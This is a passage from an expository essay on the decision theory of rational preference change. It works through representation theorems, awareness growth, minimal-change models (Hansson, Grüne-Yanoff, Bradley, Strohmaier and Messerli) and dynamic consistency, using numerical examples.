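# Rational preference change when an agent revises its model of the world

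## What representation theorems settle, and the kinds of preference change they leave open

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices, beliefs and desires should fit together. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. It prefers one option to another when it judges the first more desirable. Most of the theory concerns the patterns a rational agent's preferences should follow.

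A person's preferences may change because they learn a fact, come to care about different things, or revise their picture of the world so thoroughly that an old preference no longer concerns anything in it. An agent's world-model, or ontology, is the set of states, objects and outcomes it uses to describe the world at a given time. One question in the theory of rational preference change is whether an agent's preferences after it revises its world-model must be related in any particular way to its earlier ones. A requirement that links attitudes at different times in this way is a diachronic norm. The central theorems of decision theory are about synchronic norms, which constrain an agent's attitudes at a single time.

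### Preferences and utility

Write $A \preceq B$ for "the agent finds B at least as desirable as A". If $B \preceq A$ holds too, the agent is indifferent; if it does not, the agent strictly prefers B. Two conditions on this relation come up constantly:

- Completeness: for any two options, $A \preceq B$ or $B \preceq A$ (or both).
- Transitivity: if $A \preceq B$ and $B \preceq C$, then $A \preceq C$.

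Completeness is harder to defend than transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of comparing two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. A reasonable person might have no view on which is better, or on whether they are equal. Many theorists therefore follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that an agent could fill any gaps in its preferences without breaking the other rules. An agent that has just thought of a new option is likely to have such a gap. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable when offered, that leaves the agent paying for something it could have kept for free.

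A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for more preferred options. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. These numbers show only the order of the options, so averaging them makes no sense. Suppose one pair of options has utilities 2 and 4, and another has utilities 0 and 5. An even chance between the first two averages 3, and an even chance between the second two averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 doesn't change the order of the options, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5.

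Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, used preferences between gambles to measure the relative distances between options in a person's ranking. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If they are indifferent between Bangkok for sure and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on their scale. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75; if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4. Both scales describe the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

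This procedure assumes that people value a gamble at its expected utility, the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this assumption from four axioms about preferences: completeness, transitivity, continuity (if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B) and independence (mixing the same third prospect, at the same odds, into two options does not reverse the preference between them). They proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries meet these axioms if and only if the agent always prefers the lottery with the greater expected utility under some utility function. That function is unique up to the choice of origin and unit. Their result is a representation theorem, which shows that any preferences meeting certain conditions can be described by numbers of a certain kind.

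### Savage's framework and Jeffrey's

Most decisions, unlike lotteries, don't come with stated probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with this in 1954 by separating states of the world, which the agent cannot control and is unsure about, from consequences, which the agent cares about. An act is then a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Suppose Ines is planning her Saturday, and the table gives her utilities.

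| | Rain (probability 0.4) | Dry (probability 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Hike | Wet hike: −10 | Dry hike: 20 |
| Museum | Museum visit: 5 | Museum visit: 5 |

The hike has an expected utility of 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 20 = 8 and the museum has 5, so Ines prefers to hike. Savage's theorem goes in the opposite direction, deriving probabilities and utilities from preferences. If her preferences over acts satisfy his six axioms, she can be represented as maximising expected utility with a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of origin and unit.

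If a gloomier forecast raises her probability of rain to 0.7, the expected utility of the hike falls to −1 and she prefers the museum. She also prefers the museum if the forecast stays the same but she develops a love of painting that raises the utility of the museum visit to 12. Her choice changes in the same way in both cases, although the first changes her probabilities and the second changes her utilities. The table itself can also change, when she gains or loses a row, a column or an outcome.

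Savage's axioms do not easily accommodate that last kind of change. One of them, state neutrality, requires the ranking of consequences to be the same in every state, which is plausible only if each consequence includes everything the agent cares about. Once Ines notices that the museum is packed on wet Saturdays, she has to split "museum visit" into two consequences, and the theorem has to be applied again to a different table. Savage also requires her to have preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states, including the act that yields a dry hike in the rain.

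Jeffrey's theory of 1965 has none of this division of labour. Its only objects are propositions, which one can think of as sets of possible worlds, and an agent has both a probability and a desirability for each. Acts are simply the propositions that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition is an average over the different ways in which it could be true:

$$Des(p) = \sum_i Des(p_i)\, P(p_i \mid p)$$

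In Jeffrey's framework, Ines can have preferences about the weather itself, which Savage's framework does not allow. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she will hike, whatever the weather. Then rain has a desirability of 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 5 = −2.5, and dry weather has 12.5. If she then decides to go to the museum, both become 5 and her preference for dry weather disappears, although she likes a dry hike as much as ever. Jeffrey's framework counts any change in the ordering of propositions as a change of preference, and its formalism does not distinguish deeper changes from shallower ones.

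Jeffrey's theory is more general than Savage's, but its representation theorem, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in the 1960s, determines an agent's probabilities and utilities much less precisely. Two probability functions can represent the same preferences even if they disagree about which of two propositions is more likely. So someone who knew only Ines's preferences on Friday and on Saturday might be unable to tell whether her beliefs or her desires had changed. Further assumptions restore uniqueness, such as axioms about the agent's comparative beliefs or a richer set of propositions that includes conditionals.

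### Why the axioms concern one time

Every axiom described so far constrains a single relation, $\preceq$, and none constrains how that relation may differ from the agent's later preferences. Suppose Ines's preferences on Monday satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with utility function $u$, and on Tuesday her whole ordering is reversed. The reversed preferences are still complete and transitive, they still satisfy continuity and independence, and the function $-u$ represents them. Ines might seek out dry hikes on Monday and wet ones on Tuesday, yet she meets every axiom on both days, so the representation theorems do not identify anything wrong with the change.

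Some of Savage's axioms mention preferences "given" an event, but these are preferences the agent has now. Ines can prefer the museum given rain while the weather is still uncertain. What she should prefer once it rains depends on a further principle. Jeffrey proposed one in 1977, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences sets out. When an agent comes to accept a proposition A, its preferences conditional on A should become its preferences outright. The new utility of X is then the old utility of X and A together, $U_A(X) = U(A \cap X)$. This is a diachronic norm, and an agent can violate it while satisfying every axiom of the representation theorems at each moment.

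Each utility function has an arbitrary origin and unit, so the theorems give no meaning to the claim that Ines's museum visit is worth more to her on Tuesday than it was on Monday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about comparisons between two people, and the same reasoning applies to one person at two times. For outcomes that are the same on both days, we can still say that her utilities have changed if no rescaling $u_2 = a u_1 + b$, with $a$ positive, turns Monday's function into Tuesday's.

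### Derived and fundamental change

Suppose a friend offers you either of two lottery tickets, and you are indifferent between them. Then you hear the winning number on the radio and see it printed on the left-hand ticket, so you now strongly prefer that one. You wanted a winning ticket all along, so your new beliefs and unchanged underlying preferences fully explain the change. This is a derived preference change. Now suppose that you enter a monastery and lose your desire for money, and that this desire rested on no other preference. This is a fundamental preference change, and you may stop preferring the left-hand ticket as a result.

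A preference change is derived when the new belief and the old underlying preferences together support the new preference. Not every change that follows a piece of news is derived. Someone who hears that a friend has drowned might lose all pleasure in swimming pools without changing their beliefs about how safe pools are. In that case, the news caused the change but didn't give them a reason for it.

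Savage's framework nearly builds in the distinction between derived and fundamental preferences, since Ines's preferences over acts derive from her probabilities and her utilities over consequences, and those utilities are fundamental. Jeffrey's framework needs an extra stipulation, which his 1977 model supplies by fixing the values of complete possible worlds and letting only the probabilities vary. All preference change in that model is therefore derived. Much of social science takes the same view of preference change. Dietrich and List (2011) observe that standard models of rational choice leave no room for genuine preference change, since a rational agent has fixed preferences over fundamentals.

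The boldest defence of the orthodoxy is *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, by the economists Stigler and Becker (1977). It proposes treating tastes like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are "the same to all men". On their account, households want goods only for producing more basic things, "commodities", which also take time and skill to produce. The cost of producing these commodities can change while the desire for them stays constant.

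Heroin is their hardest case, since addiction looks like a taste that grows with use. They treat euphoria as the commodity, and consuming it now uses up a stock of "euphoric capital", so later euphoria takes more heroin to produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one dose at first yields 10 units of euphoria and that a year of use cuts this to 5. Each unit now takes twice as much heroin, so the user settles for less euphoria. But a user who cuts back only to 8 units needs 1.6 doses, where one used to be enough. Heroin use has risen even though euphoria has fallen and the taste for it has not changed. (A user who cut back to 4 units would need only 0.8 of a dose, so the explanation depends on demand for euphoria responding weakly to its price in doses.) The explanation of fashion is similar. People want social distinction, and a style stops providing it as others take it up.

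Stigler and Becker drew a testable prediction from this, so it is more than relabelling. They predicted that a tax will reduce addicts' consumption only a little if the addiction is harmful, as with heroin, but a good deal if it is beneficial, as with good music. They conceded that stable tastes cannot be proved directly, and defended the assumption by its results. They complained that appeals to changing taste have been "ad hoc arguments that disguise analytical failures", because one can always invent a new taste to fit a new behaviour, whereas prices and incomes follow known laws.

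The same charge applies to Stigler and Becker's own method. Nobody observes euphoric capital directly, so much of the freedom they removed from assumptions about tastes returns in assumptions about how people produce euphoria or distinction. Heroin also acts on the nervous system, and it would be surprising if it changed only how efficiently users turn doses into euphoria and never what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences notes that appetites vary with blood sugar and hormones, and that most adults remember enjoying things that no longer appeal to them. Better information probably doesn't explain all of these changes.

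In Jeffrey's formula, if X and Y both entail the proposition A, learning A leaves the utility of each unchanged, because $A \cap X$ is just X, and likewise for Y. Learning A therefore cannot reverse a preference between them. Anyone who wants to explain such a reversal by new information has to say that the alternatives were not fully described and that the agent cared about some further feature. That reply is always available, but each use of it enlarges the set of alternatives over which the agent must have had stable preferences all along. It is hard to believe that an agent already had a settled preference about a feature it had never thought of.

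A less absolute view classifies preference changes by what changes in the agent. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley 2008) compares three models. In the first, only the agent's information changes. In the second, its prior beliefs can change too, and in the third, so can its fundamental desires. Becker's thesis that tastes are fixed fits the first two models. In all three, the agent keeps describing the world in the same terms.

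### Four ways to revise a world-model

People use the phrase "revising one's model of the world" for at least four different events. The simplest is learning within a fixed set of possibilities. You are thinking of going to the cinema, and you know that tonight's film is in French or German and is either a thriller or a comedy. You give a French thriller and a French comedy a probability of 0.2 each, a German thriller 0.4 and a German comedy 0.2. A neighbour tells you that the film is in French. The standard rule, conditionalisation, is to discard the German cases and rescale the rest. If A is what you learned, the new probability of any B is $P_{new}(B) = P(A \cap B)/P(A)$. Thriller and comedy are then equally likely, which may make you more or less keen to go. The rule works only because "the film is in French" was already one of the possibilities you considered and had a probability above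 zero.

The cinema example comes from Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, which uses it to show two ways in which the list itself can change. Both are forms of awareness growth, in which an agent comes to consider possibilities it had not considered before. One is refinement, in which an old possibility splits into more specific ones. For example, it occurs to you that your French is poor and that the dialogue might be easy or hard to follow, so "French thriller" divides in two. If the undivided version had a desirability of 10 and you think easy and hard dialogue equally likely, then by Jeffrey's averaging formula values of 18 and 2 would preserve that 10, and so would 11 and 9. The old desirability does not determine the new ones, and the axioms do not require you to keep the average at 10.

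Expansion adds possibilities that were not part of any old one. For example, you realise that the film could be a drama, a genre missing from a list you thought was exhaustive. You had no utility for a French drama, and there is no old entry to divide. Whether a change counts as expansion or refinement depends on how you had described the possibilities. If your list had already included "some other genre", thinking of drama would have split that entry, which is refinement.

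Model replacement, the most disruptive of the four, removes the old states or objects from the agent's world-model. Suppose someone with frequent headaches thinks of their health in terms of "toxins" that build up in the body and need flushing out, and ranks diets by how much they flush. Then they study some physiology and come to describe the same headaches in terms of sleep, caffeine withdrawal and dehydration. Nothing in the new model corresponds to the old stock of toxins, so it is not obvious which of the new states, if any, their preference for fewer toxins should now favour. Conditionalisation does not help, because it can only redistribute probability among possibilities the agent already had, and the physiological ones were not among them.

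Steele and Stefánsson would draw this boundary differently. They argue that all awareness growth, even a mild refinement, is best understood as replacing the old space of possibilities with a new one, because a new distinction can change how the agent understands its existing propositions. If they are right, even the cinema-goer cannot assume that "French thriller" still means what it did. The two cases still differ, because the cinema-goer can recognise the old options in the new list, while the headache sufferer no longer has the old options.

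Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides awareness growth into two stages. The agent first revises its space of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to the new space. Preference change can be divided similarly. The agent has to work out which new outcomes, if any, correspond to the old ones, and then value the outcomes in the new model.

Let $u_1$ be an agent's utility function over the outcomes in its old world-model, and $u_2$ its utility function over the outcomes in the new one. The preferences that each function represents can separately satisfy the axioms, even if the two models have no outcome in common. Are there any pairs for which a change from $u_1$ to $u_2$ would be irrational, and if so, what would be wrong with an agent that made it?

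## Models of minimal preference change: Hansson, Grüne-Yanoff and Bradley

On one view, a rational agent changes its preferences no more than it has to. Logicians first worked out this idea for beliefs. In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of belief change, now called AGM after their initials, in which an agent that accepts a new belief gives up as few old ones as consistency allows. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson applied the same approach to preferences in 1995.

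Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Preference change and conservatism*, illustrates the problem with three restaurants. A diner prefers Afghan food (a) to Bangladeshi (b), and Bangladeshi to Chinese (c). After sampling the menus she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan, although none of her beliefs has changed. She can't reverse only her preference between a and c, because a over b, b over c and c over a form a cycle. She also has to give up a over b, b over c, or both.

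### Hansson's model

Hansson treats a ranking as a set of ordered pairs. The diner's old ranking contains the pairs (a, b), (b, c) and (a, c), each with the preferred option first. But a single ranking can't capture every state of mind. Strohmaier and Messerli (2024), in *Preference Change*, describe someone who knows they prefer either *The Dispossessed* or *The Lord of the Rings* to *Death on the Nile*, but can't remember which. Hansson therefore represents a preference state as a set of rankings, and the agent has a preference only if every ranking in the set contains it. This reader's state has two rankings, one for each novel they might prefer to *Death on the Nile*, so neither preference is settled.

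Hansson distinguishes four operations on such a state:

- Revision: the agent acquires a preference, such as c over a.
- Contraction: the agent loses a preference, without necessarily acquiring the opposite one.
- Addition: a new alternative comes under consideration.
- Subtraction: an alternative drops out.

Most of these changes can be made in several ways. Suppose someone is undecided between the films *Totoro* and *Bambi*. One of their rankings contains only the comparison that *Totoro* is at least as good as *Bambi*, and the other contains only the reverse. They then come to find *Totoro* at least as good as *Bambi*, so the second ranking has to change. It could gain the new comparison and keep the old one, which makes the films tie, or it could replace the old comparison with the new one, which puts *Totoro* ahead.

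Hansson's rule is to choose the result closest to the old state. The simplest measure of distance counts the comparisons that appear in one ranking but not the other. Making the films tie changes one comparison and putting *Totoro* ahead changes two, so the rule selects the tie. For the diner, three strict orders put c above a.

| New order | Old preferences kept | Distance from the old order |
|---|---|---|
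| c, a, b | a over b | 4 |
| b, c, a | b over c | 4 |
| c, b, a | none | 6 |

Each reversal counts twice, because one pair disappears and the opposite pair takes its place. (Allowing ties doesn't help. An order with c first and the other two level has a distance of 5, and so does one with b and c level above a.)

The case against c-b-a doesn't depend on the exact measure of distance. Compared with each of the other two orders, c-b-a reverses all the same comparisons and one more. Hansson's definition of distance requires only that a set of changes count for more than any smaller set it contains, which is enough to rule out c-b-a. The tie between the other two orders is less robust because it comes from giving every comparison the same weight.

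To choose between them, Hansson adds a priority index, which lists the alternatives that an experience has "loosened". The model first looks for the candidate that least changes the comparisons not involving loosened alternatives, and it counts all the changes only if there is a tie. If the diner's experience loosened c, the only comparison that doesn't involve c is a over b. The order c-a-b keeps it and b-c-a reverses it, so the model selects c-a-b. If the experience loosened a instead, the comparison to preserve is b over c, and the model selects b-c-a. Loosening b doesn't decide between the two orders, because every candidate has to reverse the one remaining comparison, between a and c.

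This makes sense if an especially good Chinese meal loosens c and a disappointing Afghan one loosens a. But neither the diner's old ranking nor her new preference contains that information, so someone who knew both, and knew she was rational in Hansson's sense, still couldn't predict her new ranking.

Hansson (2001), in *The Structure of Values and Norms*, calls models of this kind input-assimilating. They centre on a function that takes a state and an input and returns a new state, and they do not represent time explicitly. He contrasts them with time-indexed models, which assign a state to each moment. Input-assimilating models suit systems that change only in response to external causes, and Hansson considers this a reasonable idealisation of human minds for some purposes. Stability between inputs is therefore assumed without argument. Closeness also does not explain why the agent should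 accept the input, since the consistent ranking closest to the diner's old one is the old one itself.

### New alternatives

Suppose the diner now hears of a Danish restaurant (d). Its arrival doesn't conflict with a over b over c, so the most conservative result keeps that order. But d could go first, last or in either of the gaps, and each position adds exactly three comparisons, one with each old alternative. All four resulting rankings are therefore equally close to the old one. A state made up of all four would represent a diner who has no opinion about d yet. If she tries d and prefers it to b, two positions remain, above a and between a and b.

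Addition works best for expansion, where the new possibility was not part of an old one. Refinement is harder, as when the diner discovers that "Bangladeshi" covers two quite different restaurants. She can subtract b and add the two new options, but she then loses b's comparisons with a and c. Every strict ranking that keeps a above c is now equally close to the old one, including one that puts both Bangladeshi restaurants below c, even though b used to be above c. Ruling this out would require a further principle connecting the value of b with the values of its parts.

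In model replacement, the agent subtracts every old alternative and adds a new list. No ranking of the new alternatives shares a comparison with the old ranking, so all strict rankings of the new list are equally distant from the old one. Minimal change therefore provides no basis for ranking sleep, caffeine and water after the headache sufferer gives up the idea of toxins.

In *Preference Change* (2015), Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues give the alternatives more structure by describing them as combinations of features. They use conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, to record which preferences depend on which features. For example, a traveller from Paris to Hong Kong prefers to fly by day. She prefers a flight with a stop if she flies by day, and a nonstop flight if she flies at night. These three preferences produce a full order, from best to worst: a day flight with a stop, a nonstop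 day flight, a nonstop night flight and a night flight with a stop. Both day flights rank above both night flights because going against a preference counts as worse if other preferences depend on it.

Their main example of an unforeseen option is turmeric. An agent who has never heard of it prefers fish to soup. One day she eats a delicious soup and learns that turmeric makes it so good. From then on she prefers soup to fish when turmeric is available. Every fish dish used to rank above every soup, so her new ranking does more than add entries to the old one. The revised network makes her choice of meal depend on turmeric, and she still prefers fish when there is none. Her preference for coffee over tea doesn't depend on turmeric, so it stays the same.

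The old preference for fish survives, but only for meals without turmeric. That is a plausible account of many discoveries, since the agent presumably had only such meals in mind when she formed the preference. But her liking for turmeric soup is an input to the model. Cadilhac and colleagues hold that agents must form preferences about new things when they discover them, not before. If she had found turmeric disgusting, the same rules would have incorporated that preference equally well.

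When a new preference conflicts with old ones, their model changes as few entries as possible. If several changes are equally small, it drops preferences that depend on other features before those that do not. If a tie remains, it keeps only what the tied results have in common. In the diner's problem, one of the two smallest changes keeps a over b and the other keeps b over c. These results share no old preference, so the diner is, surprisingly, left preferring c to a with no opinion about how either compares with b.

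This outcome is as far from her old ranking as Hansson's c-a-b, since three comparisons disappear and one appears, for a distance of 4. So even two models of minimal change can yield different new preferences from the same old preferences and the same input.

### The grounds for conservatism

Grüne-Yanoff bases the demand for minimal change on a principle of conservatism. If someone prefers A to B, and this is consistent with their other preferences, they are justified in keeping the preference until there is a defeater, a reason for dropping it that is at least as good as the reasons for keeping it. Suppose that the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef. Coming to prefer Chinese to Afghan might then be a reason to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi. Grüne-Yanoff takes this case to favour c-b-a, the order that Hansson's model rejects. But c-a-b also puts Chinese above both,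 and it keeps one of the old preferences.

Being justified in keeping a preference is different from being forbidden to drop it. Grüne-Yanoff reads the principle as mandating that an agent make no unnecessary changes, so the three grounds he gives for it have to support this stronger reading:

- Cost: agents have to work out which of their preferences to adjust and then carry the adjustments through, which can be very hard with appetites or addictions.
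- Past investment: a preference stores the results of earlier reasoning, which the person may since have forgotten.
- Function: stable preferences are part of a person's identity and make it possible to plan far ahead.

Saving effort is a reason to keep preference changes small only for agents that find it hard to change their preferences. It can also be a reason to make a larger change, because finding the smallest one takes work. Cadilhac and colleagues note that the number of possible revisions to consider can, in the worst case, grow exponentially. Someone with a long menu might find it easier to rank the dishes afresh than to search for the ranking that changes the old one least.

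The value of past investment depends on how good the reasoning was and whether it still applies. A preference that someone picked up from an advertisement may reflect no reasoning. The headache sufferer's ranking of diets might reflect years of careful reading, but all of that reading was about toxins, and it loses most of its value once the sufferer stops believing in them.

The appeal to function comes closest to a requirement of rationality, because an agent that could never stick to a plan would hardly be able to act over time. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that if a paper cut could reverse a student's preference between degree courses, and such reversals were common, the student would never finish a degree. This gives people a good reason not to change important preferences too often or too lightly, but a much weaker reason to keep each change as small as possible when they do make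 one. If the diner has no plans that involve restaurants, moving to c-b-a disrupts her life no more than moving to c-a-b.

All three grounds therefore support practical advice. Grüne-Yanoff himself ranks conservatism below consistency and below accepting the new preference, and a diner who adopts c-b-a satisfies both of these. She may still have gone to needless trouble, thrown away useful reasoning or unsettled her plans, but if she has done none of these, it is hard to find anything wrong with her choice.

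According to *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision*, Bayesian conditioning, the standard rule for learning, follows from minimal-change constraints on preferences under suitable conditions. This may support minimal change for anyone who already accepts conditioning. But the diner has not learned that any event occurred, so the result gives her little guidance about which tastes to keep.

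### Bradley's generalised conditioning

Bradley's model of preference change starts with more information. As in Jeffrey's framework, the agent has a probability $p$ and a desirability $v$ for each proposition. An experience changes these values for the members of a partition $A_1, A_2, \dots$, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true, such as "it rains" and "it stays dry". Generalised conditioning extends the change to every other proposition $X$. With stars for the new values, the formulas are:

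$$p^*(X) = \sum_i p(X \mid A_i)\, p^*(A_i)$$

$$v^*(X) = \sum_i \left[v(X \cap A_i) + v^*(A_i) - v(A_i)\right] p^*(A_i \mid X)$$

For probabilities, the agent keeps its old view of how likely $X$ is given each member of the partition and averages these using the new probabilities of the members. If one member becomes certain, this is ordinary conditionalisation. For desirabilities, the agent takes each way in which $X$ could be true, raises or lowers its old desirability by as much as the corresponding $A_i$ has gone up or down, and averages the results. When beliefs stay the same, the second formula reduces to:

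$$v^*(X) = v(X) + \sum_i \left[v^*(A_i) - v(A_i)\right] p(A_i \mid X)$$

Suppose Ines is choosing between a weekend in Bergen and one in Seville. Bergen has a desirability of 6 and an 80% chance of rain, while Seville has a desirability of 10 and a 10% chance of rain. She then comes to like rain, which raises the desirability of "it rains" by 10 and leaves that of "it stays dry" unchanged. Bergen rises to 6 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 and Seville to 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 11, so she now prefers Bergen. This calculation can't be done in Hansson's model because it has no probabilities or degrees of desirability.

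The rule applies only if the agent's conditional attitudes are rigid, that is, if they stay the same given each member of the partition. Given rain, Ines must compare Bergen with Seville just as she did before. If she has come to love mist over the fjords but still hates rain in Seville, her attitudes are not rigid on the partition of rain and dry weather. The rule then requires a finer partition that separates rain in Bergen from rain in Seville.

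A fine enough partition can accommodate any change whatever. Grüne-Yanoff cites a result of Bradley's that some partition connects any old pair of probability and desirability functions with any new pair. It is easiest to see why when each member of the partition is a single possible world. For each world in $X$, $X \cap A_i$ is just $A_i$, so the old desirabilities cancel out and the formula becomes

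$$v^*(X) = \sum_i v^*(A_i)\, p^*(A_i \mid X)$$

This is Jeffrey's averaging formula applied to the new values, and it does not restrict how they relate to the old ones. Even if Ines's preferences completely reversed overnight, the change would count as generalised conditioning. The rule constrains her only if she has a separate reason to keep her conditional attitudes fixed on a coarser partition.

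Grüne-Yanoff raises a different objection, that the diner has to rank a, b and c before she can apply the rule. These options make up her partition, so the formula takes their new desirabilities as inputs, but how to rank them was the original question. He imagines a lunch menu with 23 dishes and a change in his preference between two of them. Bradley's model would require him to assign consistent desirabilities to all 23. He objects that this is unrealistic and leaves out an important part of preference change, how a single reversal affects other preferences.

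He also argues that the model ignores relevant gaps in preferences. Suppose two diners both prefer a to b and b to c. One also prefers a to c, but the other has a gap there. Both come to prefer c to b and later b to a. The diner with the gap reverses her two preferences. The other diner still prefers a to c, which now completes a cycle, so she has to give up either that preference or her new one for c over b. Hansson's approach can represent this difference if it requires only that preferences contain no cycles. If it required transitivity, the diner with the gap would have counted as preferring a to c from the start.

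Bradley represents unsettled preferences by treating an agent as a group of "avatars", each with its own probabilities and desirabilities. The agent has a preference only if all its avatars share it, much as in Hansson's sets of rankings. Each avatar's preferences are transitive, however, so any avatar that prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c, and the gap closes. (For newly noticed possibilities, Bradley has a separate rule that preserves old attitudes as conditional ones.)

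Grüne-Yanoff's last criticism is of attempts to repair the model by adding a measure of similarity. Suppose the old order is a-b-c-d, with desirabilities equally spaced, and the agent comes to prefer c to a. The table shows how far four of the twelve strict orders that put c above a are from the old order, using three measures of distance: the number of reversed comparisons, the number of alternatives that need a new desirability if the others keep theirs, and the total number of places the alternatives move.

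| New order | Comparisons reversed | Alternatives reassigned | Total places moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, a, b, d | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| b, c, a, d | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| b, c, d, a | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| c, b, a, d | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The first two orders are closest on every measure. Counting reassigned alternatives makes b-c-d-a equally close, although a has fallen from first place to last. Counting places moved also makes c-b-a-d equally close, although a and c have swapped. With only three alternatives, counting places moved even makes the complete reversal c-b-a as close as c-a-b and b-c-a. Grüne-Yanoff prefers to count comparisons because he thinks the number of changed comparisons determines how burdensome a revision is.

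The effort needed to revise a preference ranking depends on how the agent stores it. If the agent remembers each comparison separately, moving one dish from the top of a long menu to the bottom means changing many entries. If it keeps a single score for each dish, it only has to change one. The argument that agents should change their preferences minimally to save effort therefore supports different measures of change for different agents, and is unlikely to yield a universal rule about which new ranking is closest to the old one.

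Grüne-Yanoff acknowledges that his comparison is mostly unfavorable to Bradley's model, which is designed for richer inputs and includes relevant information about beliefs and degrees of desirability that Hansson's lacks. The two models probably suit different tasks. The diner can use Hansson's to restore consistency after one preference changes, and Ines can use Bradley's to work out what her new liking for rain means for her weekend.

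### Commitment and the threshold for change

Hansson and Bradley both assume that a change has occurred. Dietrich and List attribute some changes to shifts in which reasons motivate the agent, but Strohmaier and Messerli also want to explain why the same experience changes one person's preferences and not another's. They imagine two medical students, Doyle and Paris, who prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. A patient's death shakes them both but teaches them nothing new about either subject, and only Doyle switches to physics.

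Strohmaier and Messerli attribute the difference to commitment, which determines how robust a preference is. Commitment is separate from strength. A fickle lover may want someone desperately and lose interest two days later, whereas most people's preference for having $1,010 in the bank over $1,000 is weak but very hard to reverse. The model gives each preference $R$ in the old ordering $P$ a number, $com(R)$. An experience has an intensity, $I(e)$, and suggests one or more new preferences. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of rational orderings that contain the suggested preferences, the new ordering $Q$ is the one that gives up the smallest total of commitments:

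$$Q = \underset{C \in \mathcal{C}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{R \in P \setminus C} com(R)$$

The change happens only if the experience is intense enough to outweigh that total:

$$I(e) \geq \min_{C \in \mathcal{C}} \sum_{R \in P \setminus C} com(R)$$

Doyle's commitment to medicine over physics is 6, Paris's is 8, and the intensity of the patient's death is 7. If neither has to give up any other preference, Doyle changes course and Paris stays.

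The same method can settle the diner's problem. Suppose her commitment to a over b has a strength of 5, to b over c a strength of 2, and to a over c a strength of 1. Moving to c-a-b means giving up the last two, which total 3. Moving to b-c-a would mean giving up a total of 6, and moving to c-b-a a total of 8. She moves to c-a-b if her experience of Chinese food has an intensity of at least 3, and otherwise keeps her old order. If her commitments were equal, c-a-b and b-c-a would tie, as they do in Hansson's model. Unlike Hansson's priority index, which comes with the experience, commitments belong to the agent and last from one experience to the next.

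The model needs a common scale for the intensity of experiences and the strength of commitments. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest roughly measuring an experience's intensity by how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and estimating both quantities through surveys or studies, but they admit that accurate measurement would be very difficult. They also outline a version that uses ranked levels instead of exact numbers. That version still requires comparing experiences with commitments, and comparing one person with another if it is to explain the difference between Doyle and Paris.

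Strohmaier and Messerli leave open what commitments are. They might be the robustness of preferences, a property like the fragility of a plate. In that case the threshold describes when preferences change, but it can hardly be a norm, because an experience too weak to overcome someone's commitments would by definition leave their preferences unchanged. Or commitments might be separate mental states that protect preferences, like packaging around the plate. Someone could then change their preferences too easily in spite of their commitments, and it would make sense to call this irrational. To explain why, Strohmaier and Messerli appeal to Grüne-Yanoff's three grounds, and to the value of commitments for pursuing goals over time and for personal identity. These are again mostly reasons why stable preferences are useful or worth having.

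Their model also excludes cases in which the agent discovers or loses alternatives, so the headache sufferer cannot use it to work out how to carry commitments about toxins over to sleep and caffeine.

Once an agent's preferences have changed in some respect, minimal-change models require the result to be consistent and as close as possible to the old state. Consistency, a synchronic norm, would allow any of the three orders that put c above a. Closeness is a diachronic norm, but the reasons for it are practical and vary between agents. It also constrains the new preferences less as the new world-model keeps fewer of the old alternatives.

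## Dynamic consistency: when a fixed set of possibilities ties later utilities to earlier ones

Models of minimal change take a new preference as given and leave open whether the agent should have acquired it. Economists usually use a stricter condition, dynamic consistency, which rules out new underlying preferences when an agent learns something within a fixed set of possibilities.

Suppose Ines has lost her keys. She thinks they are at home with probability 0.6, at her office with probability 0.35 and in the park with probability 0.05. She will search her home first and has time for only one trip after that, so she is deciding now where to go if the keys aren't at home. Finding them at the office has utility 10, finding them in the park has utility 40, and a wasted trip has utility 0. The park's utility is higher because a stranger could pick the keys up there. Her two plans have the same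 result if the keys are at home. Otherwise, the office plan adds 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 to her expected utility and the park plan adds 0.05 × 40 = 2, so she plans to go to the office.

The keys are not at home. If Ines conditionalises, she gives the office a probability of 0.875 and the park 0.125. Their expected utilities are 8.75 and 5, so she sticks to her plan. But she might abandon it for either of two reasons. *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) uses the same probabilities to describe an agent that loses confidence in its earlier judgements after unlikely news, and comes to think the second possibility only twice as likely as the third. If Ines did the same, the park would have the higher expected utility, 13.3 against 6.7. Alternatively, she might conditionalise correctly but come to care twice as much about rescuing her keys from the park, which would raise its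 expected utility to 10, above the office's 8.75.

Dynamic consistency rules out both changes. Let $f$ and $g$ be acts with the same consequences in every state outside an event $E$, and write $\preceq_E$ for the agent's preferences on learning $E$. The axiom is:

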